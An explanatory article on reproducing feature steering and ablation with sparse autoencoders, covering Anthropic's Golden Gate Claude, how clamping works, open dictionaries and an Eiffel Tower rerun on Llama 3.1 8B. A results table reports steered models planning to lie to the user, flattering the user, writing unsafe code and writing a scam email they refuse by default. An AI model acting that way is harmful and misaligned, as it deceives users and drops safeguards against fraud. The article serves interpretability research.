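# Reproducing reported feature steering and feature ablation effects in language models

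## What has been reported and who can rerun it

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the prompt or training it further. The experimenter picks one internal "feature", such as one that responds to mentions of a certain bridge, turns it up or down, and reads what the model writes. Feature ablation switches the feature off. In the best-known case, from May 2024, the AI company Anthropic turned up one feature of its model Claude 3 Sonnet and got a chatbot that steered most conversations to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers cite such results as evidence that they can read a model's internals and that steering might be useful for safety. Both claims depend on other people being able to reproduce the results.

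### Features and dictionaries

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it.

The individual numbers in the vector seldom mean anything on their own. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind the bridge result, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from two hypotheses about how the vector represents concepts. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors. The second is that the model fits in more of these directions than the vector has dimensions by letting them overlap a little. If both hold, finding the concepts means separating the vector into these directions.

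A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the unmixing. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the activation vector at one point in the model as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes the vector $x$ and computes one number for each dictionary entry $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second half, the decoder, uses those numbers to rebuild the vector:

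$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each dictionary entry is a feature. The number $f_i(x)$ is its activation, meaning how strongly it is present at that token, and $d_i$ is its direction, the vector it contributes. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalizes a poor copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature and so pushes the network to use few of them. (The length $\|d_i\|$ is there to close a loophole: without it the network could dodge the charge by shrinking its activations and stretching its directions.)

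The copy is never perfect, and the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ can be large. Anthropic's dictionaries had fewer than 300 active features on the average token and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unaccounted for.

Training does not determine what an SAE's features should mean, so researchers label them afterwards. Because there are millions of features, they use a second language model to read the passages that activate each feature most and write a short description. They can then score the description by asking a model to predict, from the description alone, where the feature will activate in new text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats Anthropic's work on an open model and points out that a label made this way describes what activates a feature, not how the feature affects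 the output.

### The May 2024 results

Anthropic published its paper on May 21, 2024, and posted it to arXiv in May 2026. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

One of the live features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. It also activated on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on photographs, although the SAE had trained on text alone. Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature, fixing its activation at a chosen value whatever the input. At ten times its highest recorded activation,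 the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a "transit infrastructure" feature from the smallest dictionary to five times its maximum had a milder effect. When asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, the model suggested walking across the bridge, whereas without clamping it had just suggested walking.

Many of the other examples concern behavior with some relevance to safety. The table lists selected examples from Templeton and colleagues, with strengths given as multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

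| Feature label | Strength | Reported change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Code error | 3× | Invents an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5× | Gives the result that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Writes C code with a buffer overflow |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Hails the user as a genius for coining "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5× | Plans, in a scratchpad, to lie to the user |
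| Scam emails | 10× | Writes a scam email that it refuses to write by default |
| AI assistant | −2× | Calls itself a person |

The model's behavior did not always match the labels as closely. With a feature for hatred and slurs set to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having produced it. No label predicted the attacks on itself.

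The paper also reports an ablation experiment in which the prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effect had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, though they call this result somewhat cherry-picked. Choosing features by how strongly they activate can miss important ones, since only three of the ten most active features on that prompt were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect.

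All of this evidence comes from individual examples. Templeton and colleagues show that steering one feature at a chosen strength changed a particular answer, but they don't report how often this works across many prompts or randomly chosen features. They also caution that their work does not show any of the safety features to be useful for safety in practice. Anthropic later tested 29 features more systematically.

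Most people learned of the result through a public demonstration that same week. For 24 hours, Anthropic let anyone talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it told one about a car that longed to cross. Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and stressed that it used neither a hidden prompt nor fine-tuning. Outsiders could confirm the behavior, but Anthropic's announcement did not state the steering strength. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the developer Simon Willison reported that he asked for pet pelican names and got "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. The model's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included pouring the chocolate over a bridge and keeping the bridge open to pedestrians.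 The intervention spoiled the recipe, and the demonstration left open whether such a change should be called "surgical".

### Two claims in one experiment

A steering result like this one supports two separate claims. The first is that the feature represents what its label describes, and the second is that an operator can use the feature to make the model behave in a chosen way. Ronge and colleagues find that Anthropic's interpretability research is based on both claims. They note that the research therefore relies heavily on steering, both to check the labels and as the safety tool that correct labels are supposed to make possible.

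Steering is a good check on a feature's label because the label comes from passages where the feature is active, while steering is applied in contexts where the feature is otherwise inactive. If steering a feature labeled "bridge" makes the model mention a bridge when answering a question about groceries, that is evidence for the label that was not used to write it.

Templeton and colleagues found that steering usually had an interesting effect only when they pushed a feature beyond any value they had observed. They guess that a feature is normally active together with related ones, so one feature acting alone has to be exaggerated to have the same effect. That may well be right, but a model with one feature at ten times its maximum is in a state it does not reach by itself, so its behavior there is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use. Ablation has less of this problem,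 since every feature is at zero most of the time.

Either claim can also be true without the other. Templeton and colleagues concede that a feature could respond reliably to a concept and have no function downstream, in which case its label would be accurate but steering with it would be useless. A direction can shift the output usefully even if its label is too narrow or wrong. Ronge and colleagues therefore call a feature interpretable only if it activates reliably when the concept appears in the input and changing it changes the concept's role in the output.

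### Direct and analogous reruns

A direct rerun of the bridge experiment would use the same model and the same dictionary. This requires the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet and the encoder and decoder of the 34-million-feature SAE, none of which Anthropic has released. Citing safety and competition, Anthropic also withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots, and gave the layer only as "halfway through the model". The version posted in 2026 still omits all of this information. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compared the large SAE projects of the time and listed Anthropic's training data and ratio of dictionary size to vector length as "proprietary". OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4, with up to 16 million features, were no easier to rerun because that model is also proprietary.

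Anthropic did publish the formulas above, the clamping procedure, the strengths, and sample passages for individual features. These are enough for an analogous rerun, which repeats the experiment's design on a different model with a different dictionary. Any outside rerun of the Claude results has to be analogous.

An analogous rerun can test whether the recipe works elsewhere and how far success depends on the layer, the strength, the prompt and the choice of feature. Those who run it can report failures at the same length as successes. It cannot confirm or refute any particular answer that Claude gave. Applying results from an open model to Claude requires assuming universality, the idea that different models learn similar features. Ronge and colleagues adopt the weak version, in which models converge only insofar as they share tasks, data and architecture, rather than the strong version,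 in which all models must converge on the same basic features. They take their results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to be "indicative, if not representative" of Anthropic's. This seems fair for famous landmarks, which appear in any model's training text, but less so for a feature like "AI assistant", whose role may depend on how a company trained its own chatbot.

Dictionary size also complicates reproduction. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They also found that a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own feature once its frequency in the training data reached about one over the number of live features. The larger Llama Scope dictionaries have 128,000 features, and Anthropic's largest has about 256 times as many. Given that threshold, the lack of a clean feature for one particular bridge in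 such a Llama Scope dictionary would be expected and would not be evidence against the method.

Failures to reproduce steering on open models are still some evidence against Anthropic's general claim. Its paper lists among its key results that "features can be used to steer large models", which covers far more than Claude 3 Sonnet. If steering turned out to be unreliable on one open model after another, a defender of the claim could point to those models' smaller size or coarser dictionaries, but would then have to explain why those differences matter.

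### The open dictionaries

Few outside groups can afford to train a full set of SAEs, so reruns mostly rely on sets that laboratories have released for free. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released one such set, *Gemma Scope*, for Google's Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2 and 9 billion parameter models and some layers of the 27 billion parameter model. Most of its SAEs are for the base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. Within months, Zhengfu He and colleagues released 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. Only a quarter of these take the residual stream after a layer as input, as Anthropic's did.

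Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is one of two newer releases that come closer to Anthropic's setting. It covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters. It also includes dictionaries for the chat versions, which matters because Claude 3 Sonnet was a chat model. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, which helps explain why outsiders do not simply train their own dictionaries. The Google DeepMind team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

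Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) released a still more recent set in *Qwen-Scope*, covering all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, only one of which is a chat version. The team demonstrates steering by suppressing a Chinese-language feature, after which the model stops mixing Chinese into an English answer. Its formula adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, whereas Anthropic clamps the feature, so anyone rerunning a steering result on these models has to specify which operation they are copying.

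Some of this needs no programming. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts labels and activating passages for many open dictionaries and lets visitors steer some models from the browser. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstration focuses on safety-relevant features of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. The available tools vary, however. Visitors can browse features on the *Qwen Scope* pages, but they have to download the weights to search for features by running their own text through the model.

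## How a feature is clamped and what the reported strengths mean

Rerunning a steering result takes more than an open model and an open dictionary. The instruction "clamp the feature to five times its maximum" doesn't specify what operation a clamp is, what text the maximum was measured on, or how large five times the maximum is relative to the rest of the activation vector. Papers on steering differ on all three points, sometimes even when they use the same wording.

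### One clamp, step by step

Templeton and colleagues explain their clamp in a short appendix. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the same procedure out as equations and run it on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Clamping feature $i$ to the value $\alpha$ at one token takes seven steps:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and read the vector $x$ from the residual stream.
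2. Encode $x$, which gives an activation for every feature in the dictionary.
3. Decode those activations into the copy $\hat{x}$, and compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
4. Replace the activation $f_i(x)$ with $\alpha$ and keep all the others.
5. Decode the edited activations into a second copy, $\hat{x}'$.
6. Add the error back, so that $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
7. Put $x'$ into the residual stream in place of $x$ and run the remaining layers.

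The procedure repeats at every token, including each new one that the model generates.

Step 6 matters because the copy is inaccurate. Without this step, the output could change even with no feature clamped, and we couldn't distinguish that change from the feature's effect.

The two copies differ in a single term of the sum, so the whole procedure reduces to

$$x' = x + (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

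The other features, the decoder's bias and the error all cancel, so a clamp moves the vector only along the feature's direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. Computing this change takes only the feature's encoder weights, encoder bias and direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, that is about 8,000 numbers from a dictionary that holds tens of thousands of features.

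Clamping one feature does not fully "keep all the others", because the directions overlap and a move along $d_i$ is partly a move along other features' directions. If one encoded $x'$ again, the pre-ReLU value for another feature $j$ would shift by $(\alpha - f_i(x))\, w_j \cdot d_i$. Each shift may be small, but it grows in proportion to the displacement.

### Clamping, adding and multiplying

Additive steering skips the encoder and moves the vector by the same amount $c$ at every token:

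$$x' = x + c\, d_i$$

Multiplicative steering rescales whatever activation is already there by a factor $g$:

$$x' = x + (g - 1)\, f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The table uses a made-up feature with a maximum activation of 5. It shows how far each operation moves the vector, in multiples of $d_i$, at tokens where the feature is inactive, weakly active and at its maximum.

| Activation before steering | Clamp to 10 | Add 10 | Multiply by 3 |
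|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Clamping and adding are identical wherever the feature is inactive, which for most features means nearly every token. They differ once the model starts writing about the concept and the feature becomes active by itself, but the difference is small at high strengths. As long as natural activations stay within the recorded maximum, clamping to $m$ times that maximum gives a lower activation than adding the same amount, by at most $1/m$ of the clamped value. That is 20% at five times the maximum and 10% at ten times.

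Clamping a feature and adding to it differ most at zero, because clamping to zero ablates the feature while adding zero does nothing. Tests on open models have given conflicting results about which method steers better.

Multiplying a feature's activation, unlike clamping it to a nonzero value, has no effect if the feature is inactive, however large the factor, so it could not have made Claude bring up a bridge in an answer about groceries. It can only show what happens when an already active feature gets stronger or weaker.

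### One word for different operations

Anthropic's descriptions of the method differ slightly. The May 2024 paper describes clamping the feature. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic's October follow-up on 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, describes adding a constant in the feature's direction and calls the method "additive", but refers readers to the May paper for the precise details. The two descriptions give the same result for most tokens, and the October text may be a loose summary of the clamp.

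The discrepancy makes the baseline unclear in the October study, which compares bias scores at a steering factor of 0 with scores at 5. If the team added a constant, factor 0 is the ordinary model, but if it clamped the feature, factor 0 is the model with the feature removed. These baselines differ when the feature is active, as a gender bias feature may well be on a question about gender. A rerun can avoid the problem by testing the untouched model and the model with the feature at zero as separate conditions.

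Ronge and colleagues also use the word "clamp". Their main text describes the clamped feature's output as the baseline output plus that output times a coefficient $k$, so the activation becomes $(1 + k) f_i(x)$. Read literally, this multiplies the activation, so a coefficient of 2 would triple it.

Some of their results are hard to reconcile with multiplying the feature's activation. With a coefficient of 15 on a feature labeled as references to lists, the model continued "Photosynthesis is characterized by" with a labeled list. Nothing in that prompt would obviously activate a list feature, and multiplying an activation of zero by sixteen leaves it at zero. In their appendix, they instead write that the coefficients "are multiplied with the feature vectors", with a strength multiplier of 1. That describes additive steering with a displacement of $k\, d_i$, which is probably what their software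 computed. One could check this with a prompt on which the feature's activation is exactly zero, since multiplication would leave the output unchanged.

If the appendix is right, a coefficient of 5 in Ronge and colleagues' paper means five times the feature's direction, whether the feature's activation normally peaks at 1 or at 50. They describe their range of useful coefficients as qualitatively similar to the one Anthropic found, between −5 and 5. The comparison can only be qualitative because the two scales have different units.

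The October study lists a few operations that Anthropic had not tried, including multiplicative, projective and conditional steering. Projective steering removes everything in $x$ that lies along the feature's direction, including what correlated features put there, whereas ablation subtracts only $f_i(x)\, d_i$. Conditional steering would change one feature only when another is active. "Turned off" and "turned down" could each describe several of these operations, so only the formula reliably identifies which one was used.

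### Converting the strengths

The strengths in these papers come on different scales, as the table shows.

| Work | Model | Operation | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Clamp | Multiples of the feature's maximum, typically −10 to 10 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Described as adding a constant | "Steering factor" from −20 to 20 |
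| Ronge and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Probably adding | Multiples of the direction, such as 2, 15 or −20 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | Clamp | Activation values from 100 to 575 |

Jørgensen and Hansen's values are raw activations rather than multiples of a reference value, which is why they look much larger than the others. They chose the best value separately for each feature because they did not expect all features to need the same one.

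A common scale is the size of the displacement as a fraction of the activation vector's length. For a feature that is inactive at the token, this is

$$r = \frac{\alpha\, \|d_i\|}{\|x\|}$$

The length $\|d_i\|$ is needed because dictionaries need not store their directions at length one. Templeton and colleagues multiply the activation by this length, so they report $f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$ and pair it with a direction of length one. In that convention, the clamped value is itself a distance.

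For example, an Eiffel Tower feature from a layer 15 dictionary for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has a highest recorded activation of 4.77. The activation vector at that layer typically has a length of about 15. (On the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*, the vector's length at each layer of this model is roughly the layer's number.) If the feature's direction has length one, Anthropic's "5 to 10 times the maximum" means a value between 24 and 48, or 1.6 to 3.2 times the length of the whole vector.

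| Clamp, in multiples of the maximum | Value of α | Displacement, as a multiple of vector length | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.8 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 2× | 9.5 | 0.6 | 84% |
| 5× | 24 | 1.6 | 53% |
| 10× | 48 | 3.2 | 30% |
| 100× | 477 | 32 | 3% |

The last column helps explain why strong steering breaks text. Each layer of Llama rescales the vector to a standard length before using it, so a large addition shrinks the information the vector already held about the prompt. If the feature's direction is at right angles to the original vector, that information shrinks to $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ of its usual size. At ten times the maximum, it reaches the later layers at 30% of its normal strength, and at a hundred times almost none of it remains. Templeton and colleagues report that clamping at 100 times the maximum typically made Claude produce nonsense, such as one token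 repeated indefinitely.

The best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature was about half the vector's length, or twice the maximum, well below Anthropic's range.

The same calculation shows why raw values are not comparable across layers. A displacement of 24 is 1.6 times the length of the vector at layer 15 but about 0.9 times its length at layer 27.

The maximum used as the unit also depends on the text it is measured on, and adding text can raise it but not lower it. Templeton and colleagues measured it over the dictionary's training data, so a rerun that uses a smaller sample will probably get a smaller unit. Ronge and colleagues found features whose activation is disproportionately high on the start-of-text token, the marker that opens every input. For such a feature, including that token could make the unit several times larger.

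A clamp at "1×" the maximum also means slightly different things in Anthropic's and Google's dictionaries because they were trained with different sparsity penalties. Anthropic's penalizes the size of each activation, so training systematically understates activations, a problem known as shrinkage. A clamp at 1× therefore adds somewhat less than the concept's natural amount. The penalty in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries depends on how many features are active, not on how large their activations are, which removes that incentive.

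### The numbers missing for Claude

Before training its dictionaries, Anthropic multiplied all activation vectors by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals $D$, the number of entries in the vector. The typical length on this scale is then $\sqrt{D}$, and a clamp at $m$ times the maximum $a_{\max}$ gives

$$r = \frac{m\, a_{\max}}{\sqrt{D}}$$

The constant cancels in the ratio. But Anthropic withholds $D$, and it describes its steering experiments in multiples of the maximum without giving the maxima.

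Outsiders have guessed at $D$. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted shortly after the Golden Gate demonstration closed, uses rumored model sizes to estimate that $D$ is at most about 30,000, and would be about 12,000 if Claude 3 Sonnet shared GPT-3's design. A reader comment on the notes suggests 8,200, by analogy with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. The guesses are loose, but the formula uses the square root of $D$, so the typical length only ranges from about 90 to 173.

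The main remaining unknown is the bridge feature's maximum. If it lay between 29 and 55 on Anthropic's scale, depending on $D$, the clamp at ten times the maximum moved Claude's vector by 3.2 times its length, as the same multiple does in Llama. If it lay between 4.5 and 8.7, the clamp moved the vector by only half its length, which is about what worked for the Eiffel Tower. The lower range would explain why Claude stayed coherent at a multiple that ruins Llama's output. If Anthropic published the maximum, outsiders could estimate how far the clamp moved the vector to within a factor of two.

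### Other settings that must match

Anthropic describes the layer as "halfway through" the model, but steering an open model requires an exact layer number and a convention for counting layers. Jørgensen and Hansen count layers from zero and steer at 17 and 32. Ronge and colleagues name each dictionary after the layer whose output it reads. An off-by-one error would apply a dictionary to vectors from a layer it wasn't trained on.

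**Token positions.** Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token, including those in the user's question. Later tokens draw on the vectors of earlier ones, so this changes how the model reads the question as well as how it answers. The October study lists this as a limitation and suggests that steering only the answer could give cleaner results. Jørgensen and Hansen state that they also steer the start-of-text token. Many implementations could reasonably skip that token, which may change the results because every later token can draw on it.

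Templeton and colleagues prompt Claude in its usual question-and-answer format, while Ronge and colleagues give Llama the opening of a sentence, such as "My favorite drink is", and let it continue. Steering can look completely successful if it changes a single word of that continuation, but to show the effect when answering a question about groceries, the model has to bring up a new subject.

Ronge and colleagues sample 70 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the model favor likely words. They also apply a frequency penalty of 1.0, which makes a token less likely each time the model uses it. Repetition is the usual sign of steering too hard, so this penalty can hide the damage and make the usable range of strengths look wider. Short outputs also give the text less room to degrade. Ronge and colleagues fix the random seed at 16, which lets others reproduce a particular answer, but learning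 whether that answer is typical takes many seeds. Anthropic's appendix on the clamp does not give a temperature.

### Values outside the observed range

Clamping a feature far beyond its observed range puts the model in an unnatural state. By the conversion above, the Eiffel Tower feature at ten times its maximum makes up over 90% of the vector's squared length, which no ordinary text would produce. The October study concedes that its steering may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with SAE features "controlled damage", even though they defend it.

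Anthropic's explanation is that one exaggerated feature substitutes for a group of related features. Its plausibility depends on the angles between the features' directions. Ten related features with nearly the same direction, all at their maximum, would move the vector about as far as one feature at ten times its maximum. If their directions were at right angles to each other, they would move it only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as far as one feature at its maximum, and matching a clamp at ten times the maximum would take a hundred of them. It is implausible that a hundred related features would all be at their maximum, since on average fewer than 300 features are active on a token in Claude.

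The explanation may instead be that a later layer responds only when several related features are present, and that a large enough value of one could substitute for the rest, in which case distance might not matter. Clamping the whole group at natural values and checking whether the effect appears would test this. The Eiffel Tower experiment was a rough version of that test, steering up to eight features at once, with little gain. However, its features came from several layers and may have been copies of one another instead of complementary parts.

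A second objection is that the bridge feature's label doesn't fit most of its activations. To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored highly, and the scores fell as the activations got weaker. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that weak activations are far more common, and compares the label to naming water "the drowning liquid". By the same rating, the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge, and an estimate made by eye from the plot in those comments is that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations.

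Templeton and colleagues anticipated some of this, suggesting that a weak activation might express low confidence or a related idea, or might come from interference between overlapping directions. They allow that the label could also be slightly wrong. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much. Setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse, and the largest activations have the most influence on behavior. A commenter on the notes recommends weighting activations by size instead of counting them, but grants that removing the small ones still makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

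This defense is fair for steering upward, since a clamp at ten times the maximum is well outside the weak range. It is weaker for monitoring, because an alert triggered by any activation of a "code error" feature would produce many false alarms, according to the notes. It is also weaker for ablation, which removes the weak activations along with the strong ones.

Together, these objections show that the evidence doesn't cover the weaker activations that make up most of the feature's activity. The passages used to label the feature come from the top of its natural range, and the steering demonstrations clamp it above that range. A rerun on an open model can fill part of this gap by sweeping the clamp upward from a tenth of the maximum and recording the probabilities of bridge-related words, which can shift at much lower clamp values than the written answer does.

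## Rerunning the Golden Gate demonstration with an Eiffel Tower feature

Eighteen months after Golden Gate Claude went offline, David Louapre of Hugging Face wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly reproduced it. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) reports his own attempt on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic presented the bridge result through individual conversations, whereas Louapre scored steered answers to hundreds of prompts and compared them with answers from an unsteered model that he had told to mention the tower.

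### Finding the feature

Louapre took his dictionaries from another open project, which had trained them for seven of the model's 32 layers. He searched Neuronpedia for features that activated most strongly on passages about the Eiffel Tower and found one clear match, at layer 15. This feature activates most strongly on "el", the last token of "Eiffel", and is active on only 0.007% of tokens.

Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that a feature's direction would favor if one skipped the remaining layers and read the output directly. For this feature, the list includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", which are unrelated to the tower, and all the scores are tiny. Any effect on the text must therefore come from how the later layers process the direction. Before steering, the only evidence for the label was the passages that activate the feature.

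Louapre first tried the feature in Neuronpedia's browser tool. His strengths are multiples of a unit vector in the feature's direction, so a strength of 8 moves the vector by a distance of 8. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it gave at most a hint of French food and culture at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower only at 11, the strength that had ruined its answer to the first question.

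In *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs*, a video about the experiment, Louapre points out that the unsteered answer began "I'm a large language model" and the steered one "I'm a large metal structure". The answers first differ after "large", where a different noun fits easily. A list of business ideas may need stronger steering because it has no place where a tower fits as easily.

### Scoring one answer

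Comparing strengths requires a score. Louapre took his from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. A second language model acts as judge and gives each answer three separate grades of 0, 1 or 2:

- **Concept:** does the answer refer to the steered concept, here the Eiffel Tower?
- **Instruction:** is it a reasonable answer to what the user asked?
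- **Fluency:** does it read well?

*AxBench* used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as judge. Louapre used GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, so he could check why an answer got its grade.

The harmonic mean combines the concept grade $c$, the instruction grade $i$ and the fluency grade $f$ into one score for the answer:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any grade is zero, $H$ is zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give $3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. The table compares the harmonic mean with the ordinary average for some made-up answers.

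| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but no tower | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Good, with the tower squeezed in | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Helpful and about the tower, but clumsy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| About the tower, half helpful, clumsy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Weak in every respect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A loop of tower-related words | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

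An unsteered model typically gives answers like the one in the first row, which has a high ordinary average. Louapre found that picking the strength with the best ordinary average would therefore mean not steering at all. The harmonic mean avoids this problem, but it can take only five values (0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2), and 19 of the 27 possible sets of grades give zero.

The grades also depend on how the judge applies its instructions. Louapre's prompt for the concept grade tells the judge to disregard grammar and coherence, but also reserves a 2 for "stronger and more natural integration". A loop of the words "Eiffel Tower" could get a 0, 1 or 2 depending on which instruction the judge gives more weight. Louapre found the judge harsh and literal: it sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure, although the claim to be a large metal structure is the experiment's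 closest match to Claude's claim to be the bridge.

### Cheaper measures

Each answer needs three judge calls, so scoring many answers takes a large number of calls, and grades of 0, 1 and 2 give an optimizer little information. Louapre therefore computed three other measures directly from the text.

**Surprise** is how unlikely the steered answer is according to the unsteered model. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

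$$S = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_0(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the unsteered model gives to each token. Very low surprise means that steering changed little, and very high surprise usually means gibberish. Louapre later settled on a target of 1.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 30% per token if the logarithm is natural.

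**Repetition** is the share of three-token sequences that repeat an earlier one. If each word is one token, "the tower is tall and the tower is old" contains seven such sequences, one of which is a repeat, so it scores 1/7, or 0.14. Six copies of "E" contain four sequences, three of which are repeats, so they score 0.75. Louapre found that values above 0.2 in short answers tended to indicate a real problem.

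Searching for **the word "Eiffel"**, ignoring case, is the crudest of the three methods. It misses "the iron tower in Paris" and also misspellings, which the judge accepted.

Louapre checked these measures against the judge's grades using answers from the strength sweep described below. Repetition had a correlation of −0.9 with both the fluency and the instruction grades, which makes it an easily computed warning sign. That figure somewhat overstates how useful repetition is, because the sweep includes strengths at which the model produces little except loops. Almost any measure would detect those, but it is harder to tell a good answer from a slightly damaged one.

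The other correlations were weaker. The word "Eiffel" correlated with the concept grade at only 0.45. Surprise correlated at 0.57 with the concept grade and −0.67 with the fluency grade, so it rises both when steering works and when steering breaks the text. Repetition had no correlation with the concept grade, but a correlation coefficient can miss a relationship that changes direction. As the strength increases, repetition climbs, while the concept grade rises and then falls.

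### The strength sweep

Louapre took his prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 instructions for testing chatbots, which he split at random into half for tuning and half for the final evaluation. For the sweep he used 50 prompts, a temperature of 1.0 and answers of up to 256 tokens. He steered additively, raising the strength from 0 to about 14, which is close to the typical length of the activation vector at layer 15. The results fall into three ranges.

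| Strength | Fraction of vector length | Multiple of feature's maximum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | Below 1.0 | Concept grade zero, other grades near 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 1.0 to 2.1 | Concept grade rises, instruction and fluency grades fall |
| Above 10 | Above 0.67 | Above 2.1 | Concept grade falls again, text turns into "E E E E E" |

The first range covers almost exactly the values the feature takes naturally, since the feature's recorded maximum is 4.77. Steering Claude had also usually required values above the observed maximum. But the output can change even when the concept grade is zero. In his video, Louapre asks for business ideas at a strength of 4 and gets suggestions about food and bakeries instead of e-commerce. The concept grade was for the Eiffel Tower, so a drift toward France would not raise it.

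Most of the change happened between steering strengths of 7 and 9. The harmonic mean was highest at 8.5, which is 0.57 times the vector's length and 1.8 times the feature's maximum. At that strength, the average grades were about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction and 1.0 for fluency. So even at the best strength, the model mentioned the tower unreliably and wrote noticeably worse.

The averages also combine very different results. At any one strength, some prompts gave good results and others failed completely. As with the two prompts in the browser, each prompt has its own threshold, so a fixed strength will be too low for some and too high for others. The average curve is therefore smoother than the curve for any single prompt. Someone who tests one prompt and adjusts the strength until the answer looks right will get a much better impression of steering than they would from Louapre's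 averages.

### The result on 400 prompts

Louapre then ran additive steering at 8.5 on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The average grades were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Repetition averaged 0.27, above the level he associates with real problems. The harmonic mean was 0.44, almost the same as the 0.45 from the sweep.

The individual grades changed more than the harmonic mean did. The concept grade was higher than in the sweep, and the fluency grade was lower. Longer answers may explain both differences, since a model that can write twice as much has more chances to mention the tower and to start repeating itself.

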